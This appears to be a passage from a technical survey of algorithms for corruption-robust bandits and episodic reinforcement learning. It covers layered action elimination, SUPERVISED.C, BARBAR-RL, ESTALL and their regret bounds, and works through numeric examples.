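On its own, action elimination is barely more robust to corruption than optimism. The learner pulls the surviving arms in turn, keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, and drops an arm when its interval lies entirely below another arm's. If the intervals in the two-armed example extend √(2 ln K / n) to each side, the adversary can make the learner drop the better arm with 443 zeros. The learner never pulls that arm again, so no further corruption is needed.

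Elimination constrains the learner less than optimism does. The learner has to try the surviving arms evenly, but it doesn't have to choose the arm with the highest index every time. Several copies of the learner can therefore take turns at random, each with its own data, and one copy's eliminations can also apply to another. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme used this flexibility to build a robust algorithm.

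When C is known, adding C/n to the confidence intervals protects the best arm, because corruption can shift an average over n pulls by at most C/n. However, the wider intervals add regret that grows with C even when nobody tampers with the rewards. To avoid this, the learner runs two copies of action elimination, a fast one with ordinary intervals and a slow one that acts with probability only 1/C in each round. A weak adversary doesn't know which copy will act, so only about one unit of its corruption enters the slow copy's data on average, and at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units enter with probability 1 − δ. The slow copy's intervals therefore need an extra term of order (log K)/n instead of C/n. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

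For unknown C, the algorithm uses about log₂ K copies, called layers:

1. In each round, it picks layer ℓ with probability 2^{−ℓ} and gives any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. It pulls the arm with the fewest pulls among those that survive in that layer, and updates only that layer's data.
3. If the layer drops an arm, all lower-numbered layers drop it as well.
4. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the algorithm plays a surviving arm from the lowest layer that still has one.

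The first layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives about one unit of corruption, so its eliminations are reliable. It needs about log K/Δ² pulls to drop an arm whose mean is Δ below the best. Because the layer acts only about once in C rounds, this takes about C log K/Δ² rounds. Each round spent on the wrong arm costs Δ, which gives a loss of about C log K/Δ. With A arms, the full bound is

Σ [A·C·log(AK/δ) + log K] · log(AK/δ) / Δ(a),

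up to a constant, where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms and Δ(a) is the gap of arm a.

The protection takes effect slowly. In a run of 100 million rounds with C = 1,000, the first reliable layer is the tenth, which acts once in 1,024 rounds. It has to pull each of the two arms in the example roughly 970 times before it drops the worse one. That takes about two million rounds, or 2% of the run, and until then the faster layers may keep choosing the worse arm.

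Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. If one arm's reward is 1 higher than the other's and the adversary makes them look identical for C rounds, the learner can only guess and loses C/2 on average. Later bandit algorithms achieved regret in which C is an added term rather than a multiplier. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extended the layers to continuous sets of arms.

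### Uniform elimination fails over many steps

An obvious way to extend elimination to MDPs is to keep upper and lower estimates of Q⋆ for every action in every state at every step. The learner discards an action when its upper estimate falls below another action's lower estimate, and it chooses uniformly at random among the rest. Uniform play tries each surviving arm of a bandit at least once every A rounds on average, but in an MDP it may almost never reach the later states, like the random agent in the river.

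Lykouris and colleagues (2019) prove that this rule can fail for exponentially many episodes, even without corruption. Their example is a combination lock with H + 1 states. The agent starts in state 1. In each state, action 1 leads to the next state, and every other action leads to a sink, where the agent stays until the episode ends. The only reward is 1, for taking action 1 in state H. The best policy therefore earns 1 per episode, and an agent that makes any mistake earns 0.

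The proof compares this lock with an empty one that has the same transitions but no reward:

1. In the empty lock, every action is worth zero, so every action is optimal. A learner with correct estimates discards nothing.
2. Until the agent plays the full combination, both locks produce exactly the same data. The learner therefore discards nothing in the real lock either.
3. While all actions survive, uniform play finds the combination with probability A^{−H} in each episode. Over K ≤ A^H/4 episodes, the chance of finding it even once is at most 1/4.
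4. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates are correct with probability at least 1/2. With probability at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, it therefore goes through all K episodes without discarding anything.
5. In that case, its expected loss is at least 1/2 per episode, so its expected regret is at least K/8.

With two actions and twenty steps, uniform play follows any given path about once in 1.05 million episodes. The theorem covers runs of up to 262,144 episodes, in which the expected regret is at least 32,768.

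In the secret-sequence construction for arbitrary transitions, changing labels hide the agent's progress from every learner. The lock is similar, but its transitions are fixed and the agent sees how far it has got, so a better exploration rule, such as optimism, can solve it. As the agent repeatedly falls into the sink, the bonuses there shrink, and so do the upper estimates of the wrong actions. The right action leads towards states the agent has hardly seen, so its upper estimate stays high and a greedy policy chooses it. Uniform elimination ignores this difference because it discards an action only when another has a higher lower estimate, and all lower estimates stay at zero until the agent finds the reward.

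For uncorrupted environments, Lykouris and colleagues fix the failure by mixing the two rules. At each step, the learner switches with probability 1/(2H) to the optimistic policy and follows it for the rest of the episode. In at least half of all episodes, it never switches and chooses actions uniformly throughout. In the twenty-step lock, the learner switches at the first step in one episode in 40, which is often enough to explore the far end. The leading term of its regret is of order H^{7/2}√(SAK), up to logarithmic factors, so the exponential dependence on H disappears.

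This mixture still offers no protection against corruption, because false data can make the learner discard the best actions. Adding layers does not directly solve the problem. In a bandit, all layers choose among the same arms, so a slow layer's data are always relevant to a fast layer's choices. In an MDP, layers that follow different policies visit different states, so a slow layer may have almost no data from the states that a misled fast layer visits most. The slow layer then cannot rule out bad actions in those states.

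A working method must therefore direct the agent towards later states it has hardly explored, as optimism does. It also needs a check on the learner that corruption cannot disable, and this check must use reliable data from the states the learner visits.

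## 2019: layered learners that restrict one another's actions

In 2019, Lykouris and colleagues combined optimism with action elimination in an algorithm they first named CRANE-RL and later SUPERVISED.C (supervised value iteration with corruptions). It runs many optimistic learners in parallel, and the learners that receive little corrupted data restrict the actions available to those that may receive a lot.

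SUPERVISED.C does not require the amount of corruption as an input. It was the first algorithm with regret sublinear in K when some transitions depart from a fixed law and the learner observes only its own path. It also takes little compute, unlike the earlier methods for changing transitions, which had to weigh every policy. C is again the number of corrupted episodes, and the adversary is weak.

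### Which layers are reliable

The algorithm has about log₂(KH) layers, or 24 for a million ten-step episodes. Each layer is a complete optimistic learner with its own data. After each episode, the algorithm gives the data to one layer. Layer 1 receives most episodes, and any higher layer ℓ receives a given episode with probability at most 2^{−ℓ}. As in the bandit algorithm, a weak adversary cannot foresee which layer will receive an episode, whereas a strong adversary could corrupt only the episodes assigned to high layers.

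Suppose C = 100. Layer 7 receives at most one episode in 128 on average, so its expected number of corrupted episodes is at most 100/128, or about 0.8. For layer 6 the limit is 100/64, or about 1.6. Layer 7 is the lowest layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C, which Lykouris and colleagues call the critically tolerant layer and write as ℓ⋆. It can still receive more than one corrupted episode by chance, but with high probability no layer from ℓ⋆ upwards receives more than 2 ln(16ℓ²/δ) of them, which is about 23 for layer 7 and δ = 0.01.

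Layers 7 and above can thus rely on their own data after a small correction, while corruption may make the data in layers 1 to 6 badly misleading. The algorithm has no information about where this boundary lies and treats all layers alike.

Every layer uses two empirical models. The subsampled model comes from the layer's own episodes, in which the agent took action a in state s N_ℓ(s,a) times. The global model comes from all episodes, with N(s,a) visits. Their bonuses are

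b_sub = 2H√(2 ln(64SAH(KH)³/δ) / N_ℓ) + 2H² ln(16ℓ²/δ) / N_ℓ,

b_glob = 2H√(2 ln(64SAH(KH)²/δ) / N) + 2^ℓ H² / N,

and neither may exceed H.

The square-root terms cover random noise, as in UCBVI, and the remaining terms cover corruption. One corrupted episode can falsify up to H observations of the same state and action, and each false observation changes the sum being averaged by at most H. C corrupted episodes therefore shift an average over N visits by at most CH²/N. The global bonus uses 2^ℓ in place of the unknown C, which is large enough for every layer from ℓ⋆ upwards.

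The ten-step chain of doors shows why a layer needs both models. Suppose corrupted data lead layers 1 to 6 to choose the side room, and only layer 7 goes through the first door. Both models then use the same visits behind the door. After 1,000 visits to a state and action there, the corruption term is about 2.3 in the subsampled bonus but 12.8 in the global one, which is above the cap of 10. In the side room, layer 7 has few visits of its own, but the lower layers may have made a million, which shrinks the global corruption term to about 0.01.

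### How one layer restricts the next

Before each episode, the algorithm works through the layers from the highest to the lowest. Each layer receives an active set from the layer above, which lists the actions it may use in every state at every step. The highest layer may use all actions. Layer ℓ then does the following:

1. It computes upper estimates Q̄, working backwards from the last step as UCBVI does. It makes the calculation with both models and keeps the smaller result, or H if that is smaller still.
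2. It computes lower estimates Q̲ in the same way, but subtracts the bonuses and keeps the larger result, or 0 if both are negative.
3. In each state, its policy takes the active action with the largest Q̄. That largest value is V̄, and the largest Q̲ among active actions is V̲.
4. It passes to layer ℓ − 1 every active action whose Q̄ is at least V̲.

An action that layer 7 rules out is therefore unavailable to layers 1 to 6. A misled layer can remove the best action from the sets of the layers below it, but not from those of the more tolerant layers above it. Unlike the bandit algorithm, which removes actions permanently, this algorithm recomputes all the sets before every episode, so a removed action can return.

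Layers that tolerate far more corruption than actually occurs do little harm. In a run of a million ten-step episodes, the expected number of episodes assigned to layer 24 is at most 0.06. Its global corruption term would stay above the cap even if all ten million steps had visited the same state and action. Its intervals are therefore too wide to rule out any actions, so it passes on the full set.

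### Trajectory mismatch

Layers with different policies visit different states, a problem that Lykouris and colleagues call trajectory mismatch. The global model only partly solves this problem, because it records what the lower layers did in the states they visited but has no data on the actions they avoided there.

Suppose the side room has a second exit, which leads to the dead end, and the lower layers enter the room but never use this exit. Layer 7 then has plenty of data about staying in the room but little about leaving by this exit. Its upper estimates for taking the exit and for entering the room both stay high.

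If layer 7 relies on optimism alone, it may stop visiting the room before it has enough data to rule the room out for the lower layers. Its own policy goes to the room and tries the exit while the room looks better than the first door, but stops as soon as the room's upper estimate falls slightly below the door's upper estimate. To rule out the room for the lower layers, layer 7 has to bring that estimate below the door's lower estimate. Meanwhile, the lower layers keep choosing the room.

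The algorithm therefore lets a higher layer take over in the middle of an episode. When layer 7 takes control inside the side room, it follows its own optimistic policy from there and tries the exit. The schedule works as follows:

1. Every episode begins with layer 1 in control.
2. Before each step, including the first, control passes from the current layer ℓ to a higher layer n with probability 2^{−(n−ℓ)}/(2nH). Otherwise it stays where it is.
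3. The agent takes the action that the policy of the layer in control prescribes. Control never returns to a lower layer.
4. After the episode, the algorithm gives all of its data to the last layer in control, including the steps that lower layers chose.

In ten-step episodes, control passes from layer 1 to layer 7 with probability 1/8,960 at each step, and from layer 6 to layer 7 with probability 1/280. About 82% of episodes stay in layer 1 throughout, and about one in 740 ends in layer 7. If 100 episodes are corrupted, an average of about 0.14 of them therefore end in layer 7, well below the limit of 0.8 in the analysis.

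The probabilities have this form because an episode can reach layer n from any layer below it. The episode is in layer f with probability at most 2^{1−f}, and multiplying by 2^{−(n−f)} gives a bound of 2^{1−n} for every f. There are n − 1 possible starting layers and H possible steps, so dividing by 2nH keeps the total probability of moving to layer n at or below 2^{−n}.

Once a layer takes control, it stays in control until the end of the episode with probability at least 1/e. For layer 7 in a ten-step episode, this probability is about 94%, so the layer can usually carry out the rest of its plan. This matters in environments like the combination lock, where only a long sequence of correct actions reveals anything.

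### Bounding the loss of a restricted policy

In every layer from ℓ⋆ upwards, the bonuses are large enough to cover both noise and corruption. Lykouris and colleagues first show that, in these layers, Q⋆ lies between Q̲ and Q̄ and the active sets contain every optimal action.

The proof goes from the highest layer downwards and, within each layer, from the last step backwards. The highest layer starts with all actions, including the optimal ones. If the estimates are correct, an optimal action's Q̄ is at least V⋆, and V⋆ is at least V̲. Step 4 of the calculation therefore never removes an optimal action, so the next layer also starts with the optimal actions in its set. The argument stops at ℓ⋆ because the global bonuses of lower layers may be too small for the actual corruption.

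The lower layers may therefore have wrong estimates, but they can choose only actions that are plausible according to layer ℓ⋆. An action is plausible if it is active and its upper estimate is at least as large as every active action's lower estimate.

Next, the analysis bounds what a plausible action can cost. For UCBVI, the loss in an episode is at most the sum of the Bellman errors along its path. The Bellman error of the upper estimate,

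B̄_h(s,a) = Q̄_h(s,a) − [r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V̄_{h+1}(s′)],

is the amount by which Q̄ exceeds what the true rewards and transitions would give, taking the next step's estimates as they are. Apart from a smaller correction, it is at most twice the bonus. The lower estimate has a corresponding error, B̲.

A lower layer may take a plausible action that does not have layer ℓ⋆'s largest Q̄. That action's Q̄ is below V̄ but at least V̲, so the extra loss from choosing it is at most V̄ − V̲, the width of layer ℓ⋆'s interval for the value of the current state.

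This width depends on how well layer ℓ⋆ knows the path that its own optimistic policy would take from there. To describe this path, Lykouris and colleagues define a concatenated policy, written π ⊕_h π^ucb, which follows the agent's actual policy π before step h and layer ℓ⋆'s optimistic policy π^ucb from step h onwards. They prove that

V⋆ − V^π ≤ Σ_h E^π[B̄_h] + Σ_h E^{π ⊕_h π^ucb}[ Σ_{τ≥h} (B̄_τ − B̲_τ) ].

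The expectations are over the states and actions that the policy in the superscript visits in the nominal MDP, and both outer sums run over all steps of the episode.

The first sum can't stay large for long, because the agent visits the states and actions where these errors occur and gathers data there. The second sum covers paths that the agent might have taken, and the errors on those paths never shrink if the agent never takes them.

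The visitation ratio ρ measures this danger as the largest factor by which a concatenated policy is more likely than the actual policy to visit any state and action at any step after the change. Replacing the hypothetical paths with the actual one therefore multiplies the bound by ρ. Since the change may occur at any of the H steps, the loss in an episode is at most ρ(1 + H) times the expected sum of errors along the actual path.

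In the twenty-step combination lock, an optimistic policy that plays the right combination reaches the reward about 1.05 million times as often as uniform play, and this is the visitation ratio for uniform elimination. The mixed rule for uncorrupted environments, which switches to the optimistic policy with probability 1/(2H) at each step, reduces the ratio to order H.

### Why the corruption multiplies the square root

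In SUPERVISED.C, layer ℓ⋆ takes over from a lower layer at any given step with probability at least 2^{−ℓ⋆}/(ℓ⋆H), and then keeps control until the episode ends with probability at least 1/e. The visitation ratio for the lower layers is therefore of order 2^{ℓ⋆}ℓ⋆H. Since 2^{ℓ⋆} is at most 2C, Lykouris and colleagues bound the ratio by 4eCH log₂(2C), which is of order CH up to a logarithmic factor.

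For episodes that end in a layer ℓ above ℓ⋆, the bound is only 4eHℓ. The analysis treats these episodes separately and counts only how often the switch came at a particular step, given that the episode ended there. The layer's rarity cancels out, so the bound has no factor of C.

The main cost therefore comes from episodes that end in layer ℓ⋆ or below. As with UCBVI, the square-root part of layer ℓ⋆'s global bonuses adds up to about H√(SA·KH) over the run. Multiplying by ρ(1 + H), which is of order CH², gives

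CH² × H√(SA·KH) = C·H^{7/2}√(SAK),

up to logarithmic factors. The factor C on √K thus comes from the visitation ratio. A tolerant layer must take control rarely, or it would receive too many corrupted episodes. But when it takes control rarely, it is slow to explore the states where the misled layers need correction.

The corruption part of the global bonus produces a C² term. For each state and action, the bonuses CH²/N add up to about CH² log K, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N grows like log N. Multiplying this sum by the visitation ratio adds the second factor of C.

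### The regret bound and GapComplexity

With probability at least 1 − δ, SUPERVISED.C has regret of at most a constant times

min{ C·H^{7/2}·√(SAK·L)·ln²(KH), C·H⁴·GapComplexity·L³ } + H⁶S²AC·L³ + H⁶SAC²·ln²(KH),

where L = ln(SAH²K/δ). The theorem takes C to be at least 1, and an uncorrupted run counts as C = 1. It uses the demanding benchmark that knows each episode's MDP in advance, so the bound already includes the unavoidable loss of order CH.

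The S²AC term has the same origin as the S²A term in UCBVI's bound. Lykouris and colleagues first give a simpler proof that controls the transition error for all value functions at once, which makes the leading term larger by a factor of √S. To get the sharper bound, they treat V⋆ separately, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did.

GapComplexity measures how hard it is to tell good actions from bad ones. The gap of action a in state s at step h is V_h⋆(s) − Q_h⋆(s,a), the loss from taking a once and then playing optimally. Let gap(s,a) be the smallest such gap over all steps, and gap_min the smallest gap in the whole problem that isn't zero. Z_opt contains the pairs in which a is a best action in s at one or more steps, and Z_sub contains all the others. Then

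GapComplexity = Σ H/gap(s,a) + H²|Z_opt|/gap_min,

where the sum runs over Z_sub.

In the five-state river, all ten pairs belong to Z_opt, because at the last step both actions in any state are worth the same. The smallest non-zero gap is 0.4096, for going left from state 1 at the first step. GapComplexity is therefore 25 × 10/0.4096, or about 610.

This branch of the bound grows only logarithmically with K, because a suboptimal action stays plausible only while its interval is at least as wide as its gap. The analysis can therefore drop errors much smaller than the gap, which is called clipping. If the error after n visits is 1/√n and errors below 0.1 are dropped, only the first 100 visits count, and their errors sum to at most 20 however long the run lasts. Without clipping, the sum would keep growing as the square root of the number of visits.

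The rates have changed little since the first draft. In 2019, Lykouris and colleagues stated the worst-case bound as C·poly(H)·(√(SA·KH) + S²A + CSA), up to logarithmic factors, where poly(H) is an unspecified polynomial in H. This bound depends on C, S, A and K in the same way as the theorem in their 2021 revision, which also covers linear models. In the abstract of the journal version, published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2025, they again claim near-optimal regret without corruption and a gradual decline in performance as corruption grows, but they give no rates.

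### How much corruption the bound allows

If C grows as K^α, the worst-case bound grows as K^{1/2+α}, so it is useful only when α is below 1/2. Ignoring factors of H and logarithms, the leading term exceeds K once C is larger than √(K/(SA)). For the river and a million episodes, this threshold is about 316 corrupted episodes, or 0.03% of the run. The gap-dependent branch is not useful above this threshold either, because it also contains the SAC² term, which exceeds K at the same value of C.

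With the factors of H and the logarithms included, the bound is too large to be informative for a run of this size. Even for C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square-root branch is about a billion, while an agent in the river can lose at most 409,600 over a million episodes. The theorem is useful because it shows how regret grows over very long runs.

Lykouris and colleagues also compare SUPERVISED.C with a much simpler method. They run ordinary UCBVI with a fixed guess c̄ for the corruption and add c̄H²/N to its bonus. As long as C is at most c̄, the regret is of order

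poly(H)·(min{√(SAK), GapComplexity} + S²A + c̄SA),

up to logarithmic factors. Here the guess is added to √K and doesn't multiply it. If the designer sets c̄ to √(K/(SA)), the last term is also √(SAK), and the regret stays of order √(SAK) for every C up to that level. SUPERVISED.C has no useful worst-case bound beyond that level either, so Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no advantage in the worst case.

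SUPERVISED.C has the better bound when the gaps are large and the corruption is small but unknown. Without corruption, its bound is logarithmic in K, whereas the simple method with c̄ set to √(K/(SA)) still has a bound of order √K. To make the simple method's bound logarithmic, the designer has to keep c̄ near ln(KH). The method would then tolerate only about 15 corrupted episodes in a million episodes of the river.

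## Early 2021: treating whole policies as arms

In SUPERVISED.C, corruption multiplies √K because the layers that can correct a misled learner must act rarely. Chen and colleagues removed this factor by not using layers. Their algorithm, BARBAR-RL, builds on the bandit algorithm BARBAR. It treats each complete policy as one arm of a bandit and compares policies by their estimated values.

### A bandit algorithm that never discards an arm

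Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, designed BARBAR so that an arm that looks bad still gets some pulls. The algorithm divides the rounds into epochs of roughly fourfold increasing length. For each arm a, it keeps an estimated gap Δ̂(a), the amount by which the arm's mean seems to fall short of the best. All estimated gaps start at 1. Epoch m then runs as follows:

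1. The learner plans n(a) = λ/Δ̂(a)² pulls of each arm, where λ is a large constant times a logarithm. The length of the epoch, N_m, is the sum of these numbers.
2. In every round, it draws arm a with probability n(a)/N_m.
3. At the end, it estimates each arm's mean from this epoch's rewards alone. It subtracts Δ̂(a)/16 from each estimate to allow for noise, and takes the largest result as a cautious value for the best mean.
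4. The new estimated gap of an arm is the distance from its own estimate up to this value, or 2^{−m} if that is larger.

An arm with a correctly estimated gap Δ gets about 1/Δ² pulls and therefore costs about 1/Δ per epoch.

The random draw in step 2 limits how much corruption can shift the estimates of rarely pulled arms. A weak adversary that adds C_m units of corruption in an epoch doesn't know which arm the learner will draw, so only a fraction of about n(a)/N_m of the corruption enters the data of arm a. Averaged over n(a) pulls, this corruption shifts the arm's estimate by about C_m/N_m, however rarely the learner pulls that arm.

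In the earlier example with means of 0.9 and 0.5, 111 zeros were enough to make UCB abandon the better arm for a million rounds. Suppose the adversary instead faces BARBAR and replaces the better arm's rewards with zeros for a whole epoch of N rounds. The arm's estimated gap becomes a little under 0.5, so the learner still pulls it more than 4λ times in the next epoch. If those rewards are genuine, the arm ranks first again afterwards. That next epoch lasts about 4N rounds, and the learner pulls the wrong arm in most of them, losing about 0.4 × 4N = 1.6N. The adversary could not foresee the learner's draws, so it had to corrupt every round of the first epoch. Its total corruption was about 0.9N, which makes the loss less than twice the corruption.

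Some effect remains in later epochs, because the false gaps determined how often the learner pulled each arm. Gupta and colleagues show that this effect shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch, while the number of pulls it can misdirect grows only by a factor of 4. The total harm from one corrupted epoch is therefore a geometric series, and it stays proportional to the corruption in that epoch. With A arms, the regret is of order

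A·C + Σ log K · log((A/δ) log K) / Δ(a),

where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms and C adds up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round. In the layered bandit algorithm, C multiplied the sum over arms. Here it is a separate term.

The factor A arises because corruption can lengthen an epoch. If one arm always gives reward 1 and the others give 0, an adversary that sets the good arm's rewards to 0 for an epoch makes all arms look equally good. The learner then pulls every arm as often as it would have pulled the best one, which makes the next epoch about A times as long. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed the factor by fixing the epoch lengths in advance and giving the surplus pulls to the arm that did best in the previous epoch.

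### BARBAR-RL

Applied directly to an MDP, BARBAR would have one arm for each of the A^{HS} deterministic policies, and its regret would be proportional to their number. Chen and colleagues avoid this by limiting the set of policies and using the same episodes to evaluate many of them.

The limited set is a finite cover, a collection Π that contains a nearly optimal policy whatever the nominal MDP is. They take the construction from Ruosong Wang and colleagues (2020). Its size is at most

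min{(HK + 1)^{S²A + SA}, A^{HS}}.

Chen and colleagues assume that the nominal MDP has the same transition probabilities and mean rewards at every step, so the first expression has one factor for each of the S²A transition probabilities and SA mean rewards. It doesn't grow exponentially with H, so it helps when episodes are long. The best policy in the cover is worse than the true optimum by at most 8H²S/K per episode, or 8H²S over all K episodes.

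BARBAR-RL then sorts the policies by estimated gap. Group j contains those whose value seems to be about 2^{−j} below the best, and there are at most about log K groups. Each group has its own copy of a sub-procedure, ESTALL, which estimates the values of all policies in the group. In each epoch, the learner does the following:

1. It starts a new copy of ESTALL for every group, with a target error proportional to 2^{−j}, and allots the copy a number of episodes n_j proportional to 1/(2^{−j})². The epoch lasts N_m episodes, the sum of these allotments.
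2. Before every episode, it draws group j with probability n_j/N_m. That group's copy of ESTALL names the policy it needs next, the learner plays it once, and the copy waits for its next turn.
3. If any copy is unfinished when the epoch ends, the learner discards the epoch's data and runs the epoch again with the same groups.
4. If all copies have finished, it computes new gaps as BARBAR does, rounds them to powers of two and regroups the policies.

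The random draw limits the effect of corruption as it does for single arms, so corruption shifts the estimates in all groups by a similar amount. The corruption term also depends on the number of groups instead of the number of arms, so BARBAR's factor A becomes a factor of log K rather than the number of policies.

### ESTALL: assembling trajectories from shared data

Playing each policy often enough to estimate its value would take a separate batch of episodes for each. ESTALL plays only a few of the policies and simulates the rest. For every state and action, it keeps a list of records from real episodes, each containing a reward and a next state. It then goes through the policies one by one:

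1. It starts F simulated trajectories at the initial state. At each step, a trajectory takes the next unused record for its current state and the policy's action there, collects the recorded reward and moves to the recorded next state.
2. A trajectory fails if it needs a record and none is left.
3. If at least 6εF/(SAH) trajectories fail at the same state and action, ESTALL plays the policy in the environment 6F times and adds everything it observes to the lists. It then uses F of these real trajectories for its estimate.
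4. Otherwise, it keeps the simulated trajectories and counts the failed ones as earning zero.
5. The estimate is the average total reward over the F trajectories. Before the next policy, all records become available again.

Suppose ESTALL has so far played only the policy that always goes right in the river. It now evaluates a policy that does the same except in state 3, where it goes left. About 64% of the simulated trajectories reach state 3 at step 3 and fail, because there is no record of going left from there. ESTALL therefore plays this policy, and the new records can be used to simulate every later policy that goes left from state 3.

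Within one policy's simulation, no record appears twice, so the F trajectories are independent. For all policies to be accurate together, F has to be about

F = 8S²A²H⁴ log(2|Π|/δ)/ε²,

where |Π| is the number of policies the copy has to estimate. This is the only place where their number matters, and it enters through a logarithm.

ESTALL has to play few policies because each one it plays adds a lot of data. When a policy fails too often at some state and action, it usually visits that pair at least twice as often as any policy played before. The highest visit rate among the played policies then doubles. This rate matters only once it reaches ε/(SAH), and it cannot exceed H, so it doubles at most log₂(H²SA/ε) times for each pair. ESTALL therefore needs at most

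6F · SA · log₂(H²SA/ε)

episodes, which is of order log|Π|/ε² if we leave out S, A, H and smaller logarithms. The earlier method of Ruosong Wang and colleagues needed a number of episodes of order 1/ε³, because the data it collected for one simulated trajectory could not serve another. At that price, the regret would grow as K^{2/3} instead of √K.

Noise shifts an estimate by at most ε, and failed trajectories lower it by at most 6ε. Corruption adds at most (H·C_tr + C_rew)/F, where C_tr and C_rew count only the corruption in the episodes that this copy played. The factor H on C_tr is the one from the value-difference identity. As F is of order 1/ε², the total error is of order

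ε + (C_tr + C_rew)ε².

### What an unfinished run reveals

With high probability, the limit on the number of episodes holds as long as C_tr is at most εF/(2SAH²), which is of order 1/ε. If a copy of ESTALL exceeds the limit, the learner can conclude that the adversary has tampered with transitions by at least that amount.

False transitions cause such overruns by keeping ESTALL from collecting records. In the river, the adversary could make moves to the right fail whenever ESTALL plays the policy that goes left in state 3. The agent would then never reach state 3, and ESTALL would have to play yet another policy to collect the missing records. False rewards cannot have this effect, because ESTALL chooses policies using only the states and actions in its records.

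The test works in only one direction. A copy that finishes on time may still have used heavily corrupted data, and its estimates may be wrong.

### The regret bound for a weak adversary

With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, BARBAR-RL has regret of order

S²A^{3/2}H² · min{√H, √(SA)} · min{√K, 1/Δ_pol} + S²A²H²·C_tr + SA·C_rew + C_tr²/H + C_tr·C_rew/H².

Without the factors of S, A and H, this is

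min{√K, 1/Δ_pol} + (1 + C_tr)(C_tr + C_rew).

The policy gap Δ_pol is the difference in value between the best policy and the best suboptimal policy. The term min{√K, 1/Δ_pol} arises as it does in BARBAR. The algorithm runs a group of policies with gap ε for about 1/ε² episodes and loses ε in each, so the total loss from the group is about 1/ε, the square root of the number of those episodes.

The policy gap can be much smaller than the action gaps used in GapComplexity. If the agent reaches some state once in a thousand episodes and the wrong action there lowers the expected reward by 1, the action gap is 1. A policy that makes a mistake only in that state has a gap of 0.001. In the five-state river the two kinds of gap are equal, because any mistake on the only rewarding path loses all 0.4096. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a method like theirs could achieve a GapComplexity bound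 like that of Lykouris and colleagues.

The bound for SUPERVISED.C is of order C√K + C² in the worst case. For a million episodes and C = 100, this gives 110,000 ignoring the other factors, while BARBAR-RL's √K + C² gives 11,000. The comparison is rough because the two bounds measure corruption differently. BARBAR-RL's leading term also grows with the number of states S as S² or faster, rather than as √S.

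### Where the square comes from

The products in the bound come from the restarts. If a restart ends an epoch after N episodes, the transition corruption in that epoch must be at least of order √N, so N is at most of order C_tr². If the learner's estimated gaps are accurate, it loses only about √N in such an epoch, which is no more than the corruption that caused the restart. These losses add up to a term linear in C_tr.

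The loss is much larger when earlier corruption has distorted the gaps. Leaving out constants and the factors of S, A and H, suppose the adversary uses 1,000 units of corruption in an epoch of 10,000 episodes, which makes policies with a gap of 0.1 look as good as the best. In the next epoch, of 40,000 episodes, the learner may lose 0.1 × 40,000 = 4,000. The adversary can force a restart with √40,000 = 200 units of transition corruption. Because the learner updates the gaps only after completing an epoch, it repeats this one with the same false gaps and may lose another 4,000. Ten restarts take 2,000 units of corruption and may add up to 40,000 to the learner's loss.

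In the proof, the loss from false gaps is of order H·C_tr + C_rew if no epoch repeats. Each epoch restarts at most about C_tr/(H²SA) times, and each restart can incur the loss again. Multiplying the two bounds gives terms proportional to C_tr² and C_tr·C_rew. The C_tr·C_rew term appears because the adversary can distort the gaps with false rewards but needs false transitions to force restarts.

If the adversary corrupts only rewards, C_tr is zero and, with high probability, no restart occurs. The bound is then min{√K, 1/Δ_pol} + C_rew. Over a million episodes, and ignoring the other factors, regret stays of order √K with up to 1,000 units of reward corruption but only about 32 units of transition corruption. Wei and colleagues later obtained a bound linear in C for both kinds, so this difference is a weakness of the method that other learners can avoid.

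### A strong adversary

Random draws do not protect against a strong adversary, which can put all its corruption into the episodes of one rarely drawn group. For this case, Chen and colleagues propose a second algorithm, BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL, which permanently discards policies but uses a very wide margin.

In each epoch, the learner runs a single copy of ESTALL on all surviving policies and restarts it if it doesn't finish. It then discards every policy whose estimate is below the highest by more than order √K/N_m + 2^{−m}. Corruption shifts an estimate by about C/N_m, where C = C_tr + C_rew, so the best policy survives as long as C is at most of order √K.

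The wide margin costs little in the uncorrupted case. A surviving policy can be worse than the best by about √K/N_m, so over the N_m episodes of an epoch the learner loses about √K. There are only about log K epochs. If C exceeds √K, the algorithm may discard the best policy and lose something in every episode from then on. But K is then smaller than C², so a loss proportional to K is still at most of order C². The regret is of order

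S²A^{3/2}H² · min{√H, √(SA)} · √K + C_rew²/(SAH³) + SAH·C_tr²,

or √K + (C_tr + C_rew)² without the other factors. Unlike in BARBAR-RL, reward corruption alone is enough to produce a square, because discarding is permanent and the margin protects the best policy only up to √K. Restarts add to the C_tr² term, since the analysis assumes the largest possible loss in every episode of an unfinished epoch.

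Chen and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can avoid a squared dependence on C against a strong adversary. They base this on a result by Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) for linear bandits, in which an arm's mean reward is a linear function of known features. In that setting, a learner with regret of order √K must have a corruption term of at least about C²/log C.

### Few samples but too many policies

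Both algorithms need far fewer episodes than there are policies, but their computation has to go through every policy. With S = 10, A = 2 and H = 5, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The natural logarithm of this number is about 35. Adding one step per episode multiplies the number of policies by 1,024 and adds about 7 to the logarithm.

For a target error of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ESTALL plays at most about 246 different policies. The constants are large, though: F is about 8 billion, and the limit on the number of episodes is about 1.2 × 10¹³. Playing every policy separately would take about 50,000 episodes per policy, or 5.6 × 10¹⁹ in total, which is nearly five million times as many. The logarithm thus keeps the number of policies from greatly increasing the number of episodes needed, but the guarantee is still far from practical.

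ESTALL has no such shortcut for computation and has to simulate all 2⁵⁰ policies in every epoch. At a million policies per second, one pass would take about 36 years, and each policy needs F simulated trajectories. SUPERVISED.C works backwards through the states and needs far less computation.

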